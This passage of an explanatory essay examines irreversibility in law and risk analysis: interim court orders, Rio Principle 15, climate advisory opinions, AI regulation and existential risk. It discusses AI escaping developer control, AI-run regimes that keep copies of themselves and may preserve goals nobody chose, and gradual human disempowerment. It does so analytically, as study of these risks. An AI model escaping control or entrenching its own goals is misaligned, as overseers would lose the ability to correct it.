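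Brooks's more basic objection is that the formula weights the loss of the heath by the probability that the digging is illegal, even though the lizards die whether or not the company has valid permission. Judges who believe the law has already weighed such harms should ask only which side has the better legal case, and so refuse the trust's request. Judges who don't believe this should compare the harms directly, £40 million against £10 million, and grant the request. Brooks sees no justification for multiplying the two tests together.

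This objection would be decisive if courts existed only to prevent harm. But the trust is asking the judge to protect a legal right, and the company may have a right to dig. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each side could lose of what it is legally entitled to keep, which the formula roughly estimates. Brooks's own proposal weighs the legal merits against the option value of each ruling. Irreversibility also matters here, because the court can let the company dig next year but cannot restore the heath.

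### Interim orders in international courts

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, uses the same idea. It can order provisional measures to preserve the rights of either side, but only if there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice to those rights before its final decision. It must also appear to have jurisdiction, and the rights claimed must be plausible.

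After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, claiming to be stopping a genocide, Ukraine argued before the International Court of Justice that the Genocide Convention gave Russia no right to use force on that basis. In March the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, because no later judgment could restore the lives lost in the meantime. Russia did not comply. In February 2024, the court decided that it had no jurisdiction over the claim that Russia's use of force violated the convention. The judges thus partly abandoned the provisional view on which they had based the order. This does not show that the order was a mistake, because they had to act on what they could establish within weeks.

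The European Court of Human Rights can indicate interim measures under Rule 39. Since 2024, the rule has referred to an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a right, meaning harm whose nature rules out repair, restoration or adequate compensation. The court uses these measures mostly to stop governments from sending people to countries where they may face death or torture. In June 2022, it told the United Kingdom not to remove an Iraqi asylum seeker to Rwanda until three weeks after the final decision in his British case, partly because he had no legal guarantee of return if he won. The court did not need to decide whether the Rwanda policy was lawful before it stopped his removal. The UK Supreme Court held in November 2023 that the policy was unlawful.

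### How temporary is a temporary order?

A preliminary order is easier to justify than a permanent ban because it doesn't declare anyone a wrongdoer and the judge can lift it. Bray thinks judges waste this advantage when they assess the evidence once and leave the order in place until judgment. They should set time limits more often, and ask the parties to suggest milestones that would show whether to extend or end the order. But a judge who has publicly predicted the winner may become reluctant to change course. Bray (2025), in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, finds that federal courts increasingly use these orders to decide the merits early, which worsens that danger.

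Delay can also destroy what the defendant is trying to protect. The Navy had scheduled the disputed exercises only until January 2009, about two months after the Supreme Court ruled. Restrictions lasting until a final judgment could have covered all the remaining training, and a later win would not have given the sailors the practice they had missed.

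## "Serious or irreversible damage" in treaties and AI rules

Courts act early to protect particular parties from imminent harm. Governments have also agreed on how to treat irreversible damage that may or may not happen. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under this principle, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

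### What Principle 15 rules out

Suppose officials suspect that a farm pesticide is poisoning a lake. Planting reeds along the shore would keep most of it out of the water for £3 million, and a treatment plant would do the same for £8 million. The pesticide's manufacturer points out that the studies conflict. Under Principle 15, the officials cannot use that conflict as a reason to postpone planting the reeds. They can still refuse to plant them because a hospital needs the money more, or because they don't think the lake is worth £3 million.

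The principle therefore stops officials from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay, but they can still delay for other reasons. It does not require them to ban the pesticide or make the manufacturer prove that it is safe. It also does not support building the treatment plant, because it covers only cost-effective measures and reeds would give the same protection for less money. Cost-effectiveness helps officials choose between reeds and a plant, but it does not determine how much protection they should buy.

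The principle covers damage that is serious or irreversible, and the damage does not have to be both. Since a permanent disaster is serious anyway, deleting "or irreversible" would only affect damage that is permanent but not otherwise serious. Read literally, the principle covers the loss of Spiekermann's local pond, which may be as irreversible as the loss of the Great Barrier Reef. The governments at Rio probably meant irreversibility only as a sign that damage is serious. In that case, the word helps officials identify serious damage but does not add to their obligations.

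The UN climate convention, opened for signature at the same conference, repeats the formula with small changes. In the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, states "should" take precautionary measures to anticipate, prevent or minimise the causes of climate change. Lack of full certainty "should not" be a reason to postpone them, and climate policies should be cost-effective, so that they benefit the world at the lowest possible cost. The convention is a binding treaty, but its "should" is weaker than the "shall" in the Rio Declaration, which is not a treaty.

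Following Principle 15 can also be a mistake when people are about to learn more. The town with an unfamiliar chemical in its river did better to wait for the toxicologists than to buy a filter at once, but only because it was uncertain and would soon know more. Officials who read Principle 15 literally might think it forbade them to wait for that reason. The principle is more useful against governments that keep asking for further studies without setting a date for a decision. It provides no way to calculate how much to spend on a precaution, whereas Sunstein's option-based principle at least requires officials to consider which options the precaution would keep open.

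Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency must disclose any irreversible commitments of resources that its project would involve, but this requirement doesn't stop the agency from making them, even if the project would permanently destroy a valley. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the Act prohibits uninformed decisions, not unwise ones. Disclosure may still embarrass an agency into changing its plans, and opponents can use it to identify what to object to.

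### How much care a state owes

International judges have recently gone further than either text. The United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) on climate change, delivered on 23 July, confirms that a state's duty to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment covers the climate system. This duty is part of customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

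Due diligence is a standard of care, and the judges held that "the higher the probability and the seriousness of possible harm, the more demanding" the standard. They also consider what a state is able to do, so a rich country has to do more than a poor one. A state cannot excuse itself by saying its own emissions are a small part of the total, because the duty covers harm that many states cause together.

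The judges treat precaution as part of this duty, so a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" has failed to act with due diligence. This is stricter than Principle 15, which only rules out one reason for delay. States must also seek, as far as their means allow, the scientific information they need to judge how likely and how serious a harm is. In the earlier examples, somebody else was always studying the marsh or the chemical, but under this standard a capable government that has not commissioned such a study may already be in breach.

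A state can breach the duty even if the harm never happens. The legal scholar Jutta Brunnée welcomes this as a clarification in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), because some earlier judgments had seemed to require proof of damage. Other states would have to prove that harm occurred to claim compensation, but not to demand that the conduct stop. This matters for the largest disasters because a duty that arose only after the damage would be useless if nobody survived to bring a claim.

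The judges mention irreversibility in this standard only when they restate Principle 15. Their own scale measures probability and seriousness. A state would owe the same care for two risks that were equal in both, even if only one of the harms was permanent. Permanence can still make a harm more serious, and a state that ignored it would underestimate the risk. The standard is therefore close to the view that a complete estimate of a harm already accounts for its irreversibility.

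### A ban that no treaty can override

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave irreversibility a much larger role in Advisory Opinion 32/25, which it adopted on 29 May 2025 and published on 3 July. Chile and Colombia had asked the court what human rights law requires of states in the climate emergency. More than 600 participants sent in written observations, according to the court's *After the Most Participative Process in Its History* (2025).

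The judges declared, by four votes to three, that the ban on human conduct that may irreversibly damage the common ecosystem is a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*. States cannot set aside a peremptory norm, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, even by agreement, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void. For example, two countries might sign a treaty that lets one of them pollute a shared river for ten years in return for payment. They may be free to do this if the river would recover, but the majority's rule would void the treaty, regardless of the payment, if the pollution would permanently wreck an ecosystem on which life in the region depends. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, a right that states could otherwise sell becomes inalienable when the damage is irreversible.

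Unlike Principle 15, the ban requires damage to be both very large and permanent, so it would not cover the permanent loss of a single pond. The majority's examples are the permanent clearing of primary forests that are crucial to biodiversity and climate, massive loss of species, lasting contamination of fresh water, oceans or the atmosphere, and permanent disruption of natural cycles such as those of carbon and nitrogen. The court's press release uses the phrase "massive and irreversible damage".

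Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*, a post by the lawyer Markus Gehring, sets out the majority's reasons for the ban. Its central reason was that people cannot enjoy rights to life, health or bodily integrity on a planet that no longer supports them. International law already protects some of these rights so strongly that states cannot opt out, and the majority reasoned that this protection would be meaningless if states could destroy the conditions it depends on. It also held that the ban is necessary to fulfil existing duties, that general principles of law and a growing international consensus support it, and that it contradicts no existing law. The majority relied heavily on the principle of effectiveness, under which judges interpret legal rights so that they achieve their purpose.

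The argument about preconditions is a good reason to want such a rule, but it seems too broad to show that the rule already exists. People also need food, fresh water and some kind of public order before they can enjoy other rights, but states have not accepted that every law protecting those things overrides all treaties. Irreversibility might distinguish the biosphere from these cases, because a state can end a famine and then restore the survivors' rights, while nobody can restore a lost biosphere. The majority would still need to show that states have accepted that distinction as a matter of law.

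### The objection about consent

Judges Humberto Sierra Porto, Patricia Pérez Goldberg and Nancy Hernández López, then the court's president, dissented from this finding. Hernández López (2025), in *Voto de la Jueza Nancy Hernandez López*, agrees that preventing irreversible damage is urgent but denies that the ban has become a peremptory norm. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts that nobody may depart from it. Environmental treaties do not show such acceptance, because they leave states wide discretion. For example, the Paris Agreement contains voluntary commitments and flexible clauses.

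She adds that environmental law, unlike the ban on torture, is not absolute. Governments assess a project's impact, weigh the damage against legitimate aims and permit some of it, but they may not permit any torture on that basis. The objection also applies to the substance of the majority's ban, which covers conduct that "may" cause irreversible damage. If any chance is enough, this ban has the same difficulty as a ban on every risk of ruin. It has to be limited to conduct above some level of probability, and choosing that level brings back the weighing that a peremptory norm is supposed to exclude.

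Pérez Goldberg's separate dissent focuses on timing. In November 2023, in a case about pollution from a metal smelter at La Oroya in Peru, the same court had called for the "progressive recognition" of such a ban as a peremptory norm. It evidently thought that states had not yet accepted it. Pérez Goldberg finds no new state practice in the following eighteen months that could explain the court's change of position. She points out that even the abolition of the death penalty has not gained enough acceptance to become peremptory. She also cites the three dissenting votes as a sign that there is no consensus. That is a weaker point, since the test is what states accept, not what judges accept.

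Gehring concedes that the majority did not follow the method of the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. That method requires acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states. He argues that the requirement should be read more dynamically when human life is under threat. He also notes that Burkina Faso, Vanuatu and several other states had argued before the International Court of Justice that climate norms are, or may be, peremptory. But other states told the same judges that they are not, so states disagree on the point. Under current law, the dissenters have the better argument, because the size of a threat gives states a strong reason to accept a rule but cannot show that they have accepted it.

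Hernández López would have put the duty to avoid irreversible environmental damage in a less ambitious category, that of duties owed to all states at once (*erga omnes*). Any state can object to a breach of such a duty, even if it has suffered no damage itself. Cerqueira points out in *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* that the International Court of Justice unanimously did much the same a few weeks later for states' duties to protect the climate, without mentioning peremptory norms. Its ruling covers significant harm, reversible or not.

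The effect of the Inter-American opinion is still uncertain. Advisory opinions do not bind states as judgments do. Cerqueira recalls that in 2006 the same court declared the duty to investigate crimes against humanity peremptory, and that it has avoided repeating this in recent judgments. He thinks the new ban could influence other courts but might remain an isolated experiment. In Verfassungsblog's *Climate Change and the Environment at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (2026), Hernández López calls the finding the opinion's "most legally audacious" contribution. She writes that if it stands, every trade and investment treaty must be interpreted in light of it.

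### Reversibility in Europe's AI rules

Lawmakers have used similar language for AI, with more modest effects. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them from August 2026.

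A company that signs the Code must first identify the systemic risks its model poses. An appendix lists characteristics that count towards treating a risk as systemic, including whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, how fast it would unfold, and whether it would set off further harms. Irreversibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to be systemic.

Irreversibility can change what a company has to do. Suppose a model might insert false results into medical research databases. If the databases' owners could restore clean copies overnight, the company might reasonably leave this risk off its list. If the errors would spread into thousands of other datasets before anyone noticed, and nobody could remove them all, the company has a stronger reason to include it. Once the risk is on the list, the company must analyse how the harm could occur, test the model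 and decide whether the risk is acceptable before going ahead.

Reversibility matters least as a factor for the gravest dangers, because all signatories must assess four risks whether or not they consider it: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These include the most plausible routes to an irreversible catastrophe. The Code also lets companies define their own criteria for acceptable risk, and does not call for a lower probability when the harm would be permanent.

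Irreversibility has a more definite effect on accident-reporting rules. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Under the Code, a company that learns its model was involved in such a disruption has two days to send a first report. It has ten days if somebody died, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

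Irreversibility narrows the duty because the definition uses "and" where Principle 15 uses "or". If criminals used a model to black out a country for a week before engineers restored the power, the disruption would be serious but, on a strict reading, not irreversible, so the two-day deadline wouldn't apply. The company might have to report the blackout only if it also caused a death or another listed harm. Regulators could argue that the blackout was irreversible because nobody can get the lost week back, but by that reasoning, which also applies to Jones's afternoon of tennis, every disruption is irreversible.

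A company also often won't know within two days whether damage is permanent, so the sensible course is to report any serious disruption quickly and correct the report later. Deleting "irreversible" from the definition would require companies to do this. It would probably improve the rule, since regulators can do more about a disruption that is still reversible.

### Irremediable harms and body counts

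The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, make better use of the idea. They are not legally binding, but they apply to companies in every industry, including AI developers. Under the principles, a company should judge the severity of a harm by its scale, its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character". The UN's guide to the principles explains irremediable character as any limit on restoring the victims to a position at least equivalent to the one they had before. Because an equivalent position is enough, this test is closer to non-compensable harm than to irreversible harm. The owner of the felled orchard would not have suffered irremediable harm, because the payment covered the orchard's full price.

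Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those "where delayed response would make them irremediable". Suppose a company learns on the same day that its recruitment software has wrongly rejected 10,000 applicants and that its face-recognition software has misidentified three refugees, whom a government will deport tomorrow to a country that tortures dissidents. Employers can reconsider the applicants next week, but nobody can undo the torture. The company should contact the government first, even if it thinks the 10,000 rejections are the larger harm overall.

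Here irreversibility changes what the company should do today, for much the same reason that a judge grants an interim order. The company puts the refugees first because a day's delay would harm them a great deal and the applicants very little. It doesn't follow that the refugees' harm deserves more weight than its size warrants.

American state laws on advanced AI define the risks they cover without regard to reversibility. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or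 escape from the developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but lawmakers later amended it to follow California's definition closely.

These thresholds are much easier to apply than a test of permanence, but they cover some repairable harms and miss some irreparable ones. If an AI agent acting without oversight could steal $1.2 billion, that risk would count even if the banks were likely to recover every dollar. A risk that the agent would erase the only recordings of a dead language would not count, because nobody would value them at $1 billion.

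Deaths are irreversible, so the definitions cover the most important permanent losses, but they draw no distinction above the threshold. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework whether it foresees a material risk of 51 serious injuries or of human extinction. California requires faster reporting, within 24 hours instead of 15 days, when an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, whether to one person or to everyone.

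## From recoverable collapse to permanent lock-in

California's law puts a risk of 51 serious injuries in the same category as a risk of human extinction. The many disasters between these two differ in how much would survive and be able to recover.

| Outcome | People | Institutions and industry | Ability to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death with institutions intact | Many survive | Still working | Kept |
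| Collapse with recovery | Some survive | Lost, then rebuilt | Kept or regained |
| Collapse without recovery | Some survive | Lost for good | Too weak to rebuild |
| Lock-in | Possibly everyone survives | Still working | Lost for good |
| Extinction | None | None | None |

Lock-in is a state in which institutions, values or power relations persist because nobody can still change them. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be an example, even if it had come to power without killing anyone. A plague that killed half of humanity would be far deadlier, but society could recover from it if governments and farms kept working.

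The table has separate columns for human survival, the capacities of civilisation and people's influence over their own future because people can lose one of these and keep the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the three as separate matters. Keeping one does not make up for losing another permanently. The order of the last three rows is open to argument, but only extinction is certain to be an absorbing state. A collapse or a dictatorship is permanent only if something keeps preventing recovery.

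### Two ways to draw the lines

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts existential catastrophes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. Humanity may die out before then. It may survive but never reach maturity, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation. This includes a collapse without recovery, a repeating cycle of collapses, and a plateau where progress stops. Humanity may also reach maturity with serious flaws that cannot be fixed, for example if machines that feel nothing replace conscious people. Or it may reach maturity without such flaws and ruin its prospects afterwards.

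Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and classifies such catastrophes by the kind of world they leave. Humanity may be extinct, civilisation may have collapsed for good, or civilisation may survive in a terrible form that nobody can escape. Ord divides these inescapable dystopias by who wants them. A small group may force one on everyone else, most people may want one because they hold a mistaken ideology, or nobody may want it, as when competition pushes everyone into it.

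The two schemes cover mostly the same outcomes, but both depend on judgements about what is valuable. Suppose a world government ends all research in 2100 and keeps ten billion people healthy and content until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Bostrom would count this as permanent stagnation. Ord could count it as a dystopia that people want, since they have given up everything further progress might have brought. Someone would reject both labels if they thought a billion years of contented life on Earth was most of what humanity could hope for. Bostrom accepts that people need a theory of value to recognise a flawed future, though they don't need one to recognise extinction.

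A tyranny that lasts a thousand years and then falls is not an existential catastrophe on either scheme, because humanity recovers its prospects. The loss of freedom is still irreversible for the people who live and die under it.

### The chance of disaster and the chance of no recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula for how these outcomes contribute to existential risk. It applies to any catastrophe, although they use it for those that AI might cause:

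Existential risk = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given a catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

P stands for probability, and "no recovery" means that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses the capacities of its civilisation or its influence over its future. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates, so these numbers are only illustrative. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening this century, and humanity would have a 5% chance of never recovering from it, the existential risk by this route is 0.1%.

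The last term covers lock-in that happens gradually, without a disaster. If the probability of that is 0.3%, the total risk is 0.4%. An analyst who studied only catastrophes would then miss three quarters of the risk.

Halving the chance of the catastrophe and halving the chance of no recovery would each reduce the 0.1% to 0.05%. Preventing the catastrophe is better, because it also saves the people who would have died in it. But food stores, seed banks and printed manuals can help after many kinds of disaster, including ones nobody predicted.

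The chance of no recovery after a catastrophe can also rise when the world becomes safer. Suppose the 2% consists of a 1% chance of a pandemic from which recovery is certain and a 1% chance of a war that has a 10% chance of ending civilisation for good. If better vaccines remove the pandemic risk, the chance of no recovery after a catastrophe doubles from 5% to 10%, because only the war is left. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise comparing the whole product instead of the chance of recovery alone.

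The calculation also depends on what counts as recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* points out that writers on the subject rarely define it, and suggests that a civilisation only needs to regain the technology to cause its own collapse to count as recovered. This definition is useful because it makes clear that recovery brings people back to a dangerous point. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* likewise follows survivors from a struggle for survival, through preindustrial and industrial life, to a "time of perils", and then to other planets and stars.

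Suppose a civilisation has already learned to manage most of its dangerous technologies and has a 95% chance of getting safely past the rest. If it collapses, it has a 90% chance of rebuilding, but it must then face all those technologies again, with only a 70% chance of getting through. Collapse therefore lowers its chance of a safe future from 95% to 63%. Failure to rebuild accounts for less than a third of that drop.

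Civilisation is unlikely to keep collapsing and recovering indefinitely. Bostrom notes that repeated collapse needs a cause that is strong enough to destroy civilisation each time, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur even though each civilisation tries to learn from the last. If each cycle had a 20% chance of ending in technological maturity and a 10% chance of ending in extinction, the chance of still being in the cycle after ten rounds would be about 3%.

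### What past disasters show

Populations have recovered from enormous losses. In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans and about a tenth of humanity. The video channel A Happier World, summarising a chapter on collapse by the philosopher William MacAskill, reports that Europe's population returned to its earlier level in about two centuries and that the plague did little to hold back the continent's technology or economy. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed nine in ten of the city's buildings. Some trains and water pumps were running again within days, and the population returned to its earlier size within a decade.

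In both cases, much of the wider society kept working. Hiroshima belonged to a country that could send food, engineers and new residents, and most European survivors of the plague were farmers who could keep farming. The fall of Rome is closer to a true collapse. The city did not exceed its ancient peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years later. Even this collapse was partial and slow. Luke Kemp, a researcher quoted in Grist, writes that a peasant in Spain might hardly have noticed it.

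No collapse in recorded history has killed more than a fifth of humanity. The past therefore provides good evidence that societies recover when their neighbours survive, but much less evidence about what would happen if every industrial society failed at once.

### Would the survivors die out?

Since there is no precedent for a worldwide collapse, researchers have to reason from the number of survivors and what they would need. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), Rodriguez thinks extinction within a generation would be "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity died but buildings and machines survived, "very unlikely" if a nuclear war killed 90% of people and cooled the climate, and "fairly unlikely" if 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people on a damaged and colder planet.

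In the milder cases, Rodriguez estimates that once the population had fallen far enough, survivors could live for a year to a decade on the stored food and other supplies left behind. They could use that time to learn to farm and fish. A population of only 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, might have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Even a smaller group would not necessarily die out.

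Survivors would probably also live in many separate groups, and humanity dies out only if every group does. Suppose 8 million survivors form 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45%, and with eight groups of a million, 92%. But Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group as large as 100,000 would have a 99% chance of dying out. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

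The weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 10% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a persistent disease that travels between them, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. A local drought would not affect groups on other continents, but an enemy that deliberately searched for survivors might reach them.

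Some of the evidence is also weak. Rodriguez describes the sources for her estimates of leftover supplies as particularly poor, and she spent only an hour or two on whether conflict would kill the survivors of a moderate pandemic. She mentions the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped men died in the Arctic because they didn't know how the local Inuit hunted. She answers that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and that libraries contain survival guides for every kind of environment. This is persuasive for the milder cases. For the worst case, her calculations are more useful for showing what a pessimist has to believe than for estimating the actual risk.

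### Could they rebuild?

Humanity could survive a catastrophe without recovering from it. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would remain, roughly the world population in 2500 BC. They would have more to work with than people did then, including metal tools, engines to take apart, and books that explain germs, fertiliser and electricity, and some of them would be engineers and chemists. A Happier World concludes that they would probably industrialise again, though it might take centuries.

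Survivors would also lack much of the easily accessible coal that the first industrial societies had, because miners have already taken it. They might find it hard to build modern renewable energy without an industrial economy. A Happier World therefore gives preserving accessible coal as an additional reason to close coal-fired power stations.

History is an uncertain guide to how long rebuilding would take. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so they could probably do it again in a suitable climate. The Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread, and a single case doesn't show whether industrialization was almost inevitable or a matter of luck.

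A slow recovery can still succeed. If rebuilding took 1,000 years, the chance of natural causes ending humanity first would be less than about 7%, based on Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound of one in 14,000 for the annual risk. That bound comes from an era without advanced technology, so it applies fairly well to a collapsed world.

Bostrom thinks that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why civilisation would not recover. The possible reasons he suggests include the destruction of a critical resource, an irreversible decline in the human gene pool, and a discovery that nobody can erase and that lets tiny groups bring down any civilisation. Expensive coal would delay recovery, but it would make the collapse permanent only if survivors could never find a substitute.

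Haydn Belfield reviewed this question in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023). In a comment on A Happier World's script, he summarized his conclusion that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely but can't be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Survivors might fully rebuild their industry and still live under warlords. If those rulers then gained the means to stay in power indefinitely, the collapse would have led to lock-in.

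### How a regime could stop changing

Whether a regime is permanent depends on its hazard rate, here the chance that a surviving regime falls within the next century. If that chance stays at 10%, the regime will probably fall within seven centuries, and it has only about a one in 38,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves every century, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. Anyone who predicts lock-in therefore has to explain what would keep reducing the chance that the regime falls.

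Regimes have usually changed because rulers died, successors wanted different things, officials reinterpreted their orders, soldiers refused to shoot, or foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could remove most of these causes. They think an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions, and possibly trillions, of years.

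Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how permanent lock-in might happen. Suppose an alliance controls all the world's armies and has a charter that reserves public office for members of one religion. The alliance first trains an AI that understands the charter and aims to enforce it, then gives the AI the power to do so, which could include control of the police and the weapons. The AI does not age or take bribes, and it need not rely on soldiers who might change sides.

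The alliance also stores copies of the AI in many places. If each of ten sites had a 1% chance of destruction every year, and the AI replaced any lost copies before the next year, the chance of losing all ten in any given year would be about one in 100 billion billion. Like Rodriguez's calculation, this one assumes that failures are independent, but one war or computer virus might reach all ten sites.

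The AIs that do the daily work will learn from experience, and their goals may drift. Forethought suggests that the institution could reload the original AI, unchanged, from storage and have it check whether its successors still follow the charter. Human institutions have no equivalent, because judges can read an old constitution but cannot put new questions to the people who wrote it.

Finnveden and colleagues say their conclusion holds only if developers can reliably give an AI the intended goals and the institution is strong enough to defeat any rival. Neither condition holds today. If developers failed to give the AI the intended goals, people might still not regain control, because the AI could use the same methods to preserve goals that nobody had chosen. Situations will also arise that nobody foresaw when writing the charter, and even an AI that is perfectly loyal to it may have to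 choose between several readings. The steps make very long-lasting rule look technically possible, but they don't show how likely anyone is to attempt it or succeed.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill defends the weaker claim that events this century other than extinction could affect the distant future, even if no single regime lasts forever. He is responding to the view that the effects of everything except extinction will fade. Besides AI-run institutions, he considers rulers who never need a successor because technology extends their lives indefinitely. People who design new kinds of minds could choose the values of later generations. The first groups to settle other star systems might be able to hold them against everyone who came later, though that depends on whether defence is easier than attack across such distances, which nobody knows.

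### Losing influence without a takeover

In those examples, somebody wants the regime to last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that people could lose control of their future even if nobody plans it and no AI rebels. The paper points out that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work to run. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the second reason disappears.

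A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages needs healthy, educated citizens who are willing to work, and it has to worry if they strike or emigrate. If AI companies instead provided 90% of its revenue, and machines staffed its offices and patrolled its streets, a general strike would do it very little harm. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments often depend less on their citizens and give them less attention.

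Losses in one area can then make losses in another harder to reverse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits influencing politicians, who may write rules that favour further automation. If AI also produces most news and entertainment, it affects what voters want. Each step may be sensible on its own, because a firm that refuses to automate loses customers to competitors that do. By the time most people object, they may still be able to vote but have little other bargaining power.

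Kulveit and colleagues support this with historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, but no experiments. One reason for doubt is that many people already keep their influence without working. Pensioners cannot strike, but governments treat them generously because they vote. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, so their position may not show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

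Handing decisions to machines also differs from losing the power to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people often delegate while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge. They count a loss of influence as an existential catastrophe only if it is extensive enough to curtail humanity's future and nobody can realistically reverse it. Gradual change gives people more time to notice it than a sudden seizure of power would, but this helps only if they act while they still have some leverage.

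### Feedback between models and beliefs

A society can also become stuck because its members stop correcting their mistakes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studies one way this could happen. Language models learn beliefs from what people write, repeat those beliefs to millions of users, and then learn from what the users write next. People may treat a model's answer as independent confirmation of something it learned from them.

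Suppose everyone in a group thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and a model trained on their writing gives the same figure. A user who started from even odds and treats the two figures as independent opinions will combine them and arrive at 69%. If the developer trains the next model on the users' new opinions, the same reasoning takes users to 84%, and one more round takes them to 96%, even though they have learned nothing new.

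Qiu and colleagues tested the idea in three ways. They built a mathematical model in which people and an AI adviser learn from each other, and showed that enough mutual trust can leave the whole group confident in a false belief. They ran simulations in which language models played the people and the adviser, and found that diversity fell. Finally, they measured the diversity of concepts in real ChatGPT conversations and found sudden, lasting drops after OpenAI released new versions.

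The model and the simulations show that the loop can work, but their results depend on how much trust the researchers assume. The conversation records come from real people, but the drops in variety have other possible explanations. For example, a new version that was better at programming might have attracted more programmers, making the conversations less varied without anyone changing their mind. Even if the loop caused the drops, they are a long way from lock-in, because users can read other things and developers can change how they train their models. The study is better evidence for a pressure towards uniformity than for a permanent effect.

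### Doubts about permanence

No regime in history has been permanent. The Nazis' promised thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years, and even the longest-lived religions and dynasties have changed a great deal. This is strong evidence against lock-in by ordinary political means, but weaker evidence about regimes run by AI, which might avoid the deaths, quarrels and defections that ended earlier ones. However, the prediction that AI could make a regime permanent rests entirely on arguments about institutions that nobody has built, so nobody should be very confident in it.

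Nobody can observe that a collapse is permanent, either. Someone who looked at a ruined civilisation after 500 years could report that it had not recovered yet, but not that it never would. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that forecasters who mean "no recovery by a certain date" say so, and that anyone who claims a loss is irreversible give separate evidence that no realistic route back will appear. Confusing the two claims can change the risk estimate. Suppose the 5% in the earlier example was really the chance of no recovery within 500 years, and half of the civilisations that had not recovered by then would do so later. The chance of never recovering is then 2.5%, and the existential risk by way of catastrophe is 0.05% instead of 0.1%.

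Bostrom argues that plateaus and repeated collapses become less likely to continue the further ahead one looks. People who warn of lock-in can estimate how long a state would last and what it would take to end it, instead of claiming that it would be literally permanent. Such an estimate is enough for most practical purposes, because a regime that could last 10,000 years is worth great efforts to prevent even if it would eventually fall.

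Some lasting commitments are also good. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids amendments that would abolish its protection of human dignity or its democratic principles. A permanent worldwide ban on slavery would remove a choice from every later generation, but few people would object. Keeping that choice open has little option value, because it is hard to imagine learning anything that would justify bringing slavery back.

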